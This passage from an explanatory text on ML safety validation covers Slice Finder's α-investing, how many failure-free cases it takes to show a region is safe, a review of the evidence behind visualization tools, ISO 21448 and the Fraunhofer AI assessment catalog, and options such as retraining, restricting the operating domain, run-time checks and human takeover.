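Loss is a score for how bad a prediction is, and σ₁² and σ₂² are its variances inside and outside the group. A φ of 1 means the two average losses differ by about one standard deviation. The second requirement is useful because, in a large dataset, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. In a model that predicts income from census data, φ was 0.28 for men and 0.33 for people with doctorates. The user sets the minimum φ with a slider.

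For the significance test, Slice Finder uses a method called α-investing. The program starts with a budget, such as 0.05, spends some of it on each test and earns some back whenever a test finds a significant difference. It can therefore continue for as long as the user likes while keeping

expected false discoveries / expected total discoveries ≤ α.

This is a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni's, since a long list may contain a few false entries. The program uses much of its allowance for false positives on the groups with the fewest conditions and the most examples, where Chung and colleagues expect to find most of the real problems. On the census data, the method was slightly more accurate than Bonferroni and another standard correction.

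For safety work, the preference for large groups is a drawback, because small regions can be unsafe too. The budget also covers only the program's own tests, not the plots a user looked at beforehand. And the correction can't help if people skip it, as Chung and colleagues did in most of their experiments by assuming that every group was significant. One search method's top five groups for the census data included one with seven people and one with five.

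### How many cases it takes to show that a region is safe

Suppose the pipeline company fixes the rain problem and wants to show that the model now fails on fewer than one in 1,000 rainy photographs. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n independent photographs without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

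The company therefore needs about 3,000 rainy photographs without a single failure. In general, this number is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 4,700 in total. Since only 2% of its photographs show rain, it would need about 150,000 photographs from ordinary use to get 3,000 rainy ones.

The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames from one snowy drive share the same road, camera and snowfall, so they are weak evidence about snow in general. Similarly, the heartbeat model's thousands of test beats came from at most 47 patients.

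Showing that a region is dangerous takes far less evidence than showing that it is safe. If a model fails on five of 20 randomly chosen cases, its failure rate is almost certainly above one in 1,000. But if it fails on none of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. An expert who examines a few dozen cases can therefore discover a serious problem but can't rule one out.

### The evidence behind published tools

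Many papers on visual tools claim that the tools help people improve models in general. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined the evidence for such claims in 52 papers from visualization research for machine learning. They chose papers that emphasised human expertise, so these were not a random sample of the field. They did not grade each paper's evidence as adequate or inadequate, but they counted what it consisted of:

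| What the paper reports | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |
| An action that somebody took because of a finding | 27 |
| Such an action by an expert other than in the authors' own examples | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its development | 19 |

When researchers consulted people about what a tool should do, they mostly chose machine learning experts (26 papers) rather than domain experts (five). By another count, only five papers included both. These early studies involved two to 20 people, and in three papers the experts were the authors. Several teams later asked the same experts to evaluate the finished tool.

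The papers also covered a narrow range of data and models. Nine used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 and six used MNIST, all standard image collections that researchers know well. Twenty of the tools were for convolutional neural networks, a common design for image models. A tool that reveals a familiar pattern in a familiar dataset may not help anyone find an unknown region in hospital records. Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof, because it shows that a tool can help but not that it helps on average.

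They also defend this work. Much of it resembles a design study, in which researchers build a display for one group's real problem and report what they learned. It is meant to explore what is possible, and it may be too early to expect the results to generalize. They object, however, to papers that draw general conclusions from such studies.

This defence is fair for many of the cases in earlier sections. The ScrutinAI walk-through had no comparison group, but it was enough to alert developers to a questionable labelling rule. It would not justify replacing an existing safety test with ScrutinAI. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that researchers report a model's performance before and after a change, along with the time and effort they spent finding their examples. Reporting time and effort would help readers judge how many searches failed for each one that succeeded.

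### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) includes exploration in a larger safety process for road vehicles. The standard covers hazards that can occur even when nothing is broken, such as an emergency braking system mistaking a road sign for a vehicle and braking on a highway. It calls the circumstance that leads to the mistake a triggering condition. An expert's description of an unsafe region, such as "low sun behind a sign", often lists possible triggering conditions.

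The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The size of an area reflects the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so one common and deadly scenario can pose more risk than a hundred rare and mild ones.

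Exploration turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, developers who find a previously unknown hazardous scenario during validation have to reduce its risk or show that the risk is acceptable. However, finding some of these scenarios does not reveal how many remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how likely they are.

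Exploration can therefore provide evidence that a hazard exists, and one reproducible failure can be enough. A team can also use it to choose which conditions to test. But it is not enough to show that the remaining risk is low, however long the experts searched. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the team knows how often such searches succeed, for instance from a trial with planted flaws. The standard's example of a validation target is a test run of a set length without hazardous behaviour. Showing that such behaviour occurs less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without an incident, by the same calculation as for the welds.

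According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard also requires developers to monitor the system in the field after release, which can include checking whether the original estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), the AI Assessment Catalog from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, covers AI applications more broadly and deals with visual interfaces directly. It treats such an interface as a way of making a model transparent to experts. Mock and Akila, who worked on the catalog, also worked on ScrutinAI. According to the catalog, developers who use an interface should document what it is, how they searched for weaknesses with it and which ones they found. If people will keep using it while the application is in operation, the developers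 should document that process too. They may also have to supply metadata for the test examples.

The catalogue requires developers to show that people with enough domain knowledge helped choose the criteria for judging such methods, or explain why this was unnecessary. It also requires a check that an explanation depends on the model. For instance, developers can retrain an image classifier on randomly assigned labels. If the heat maps meant to explain its decisions hardly change, they may only be showing edges in the picture.

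An auditor can use a record of how people searched to estimate how many comparisons they made. The record does not give a failure rate, however, and the catalogue covers reliability separately. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) reports that the catalogue organised earlier assessments well but required a lot of paperwork. It adds that technical tests during an audit can reveal subgroups on which a model performs poorly and which a review of documents may miss.

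### Responding to a confirmed region

The most obvious response is to collect more examples from the region and retrain the model. This can fail if the new examples repeat the original problem, as more records from the same hospitals would have done for the pneumonia model. Retraining can also move errors to other regions, as it did with green lights in the Bosch traffic light detector, so the team has to retest those regions. It should preferably use new held-out data, since the old test set has already influenced the changes.

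A company can instead restrict the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it suspended driverless freeway rides. A whole type of road is easy to exclude because a map shows where it is, but a lane that a crew closed an hour ago is much harder because the car must first recognise the closure. People may also ignore a restriction. ISO gives the example of a driver who activates a highway function in a city, where the car fails to react to a stop sign. A restriction also helps only if the alternative is safer. If the pipeline company stops using its model in the rain and nobody inspects those welds, it may miss more cracks.

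A run-time check is a program that examines each input during use and blocks or flags those that seem to fall in the unsafe region. Suppose a rain detector flags 90% of rainy photographs and 5% of dry ones. Out of 10,000 photographs, 200 of them rainy, it flags 180 rainy and 490 dry ones. Inspectors then have 670 photographs to review, and because 73% of the flags are false, they may be tempted to switch the check off. The detector also misses 20 rainy photographs. At its usual error rate in rain, the model would get six of these wrong, compared with 60 errors in rain without the check. The number could be higher if the detector misses the photographs in which streaks look most like cracks. A check based on the model's own confidence has a similar weakness, because it misses confident errors.

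The remaining option is to hand the decision to a person, which works only if the person has enough time and attention to take over. ISO describes a hands-free highway assistant with known perception problems, whose driver is supposed to watch the road but falls asleep. A camera that monitors the driver can reduce this risk, but it may fail too, and low sun might blind it and the road camera at once. The model's answer can also mislead an alert person, as it often did in the heartbeat study. A weld inspector who takes over in the rain should therefore judge the photograph before seeing the model's answer.
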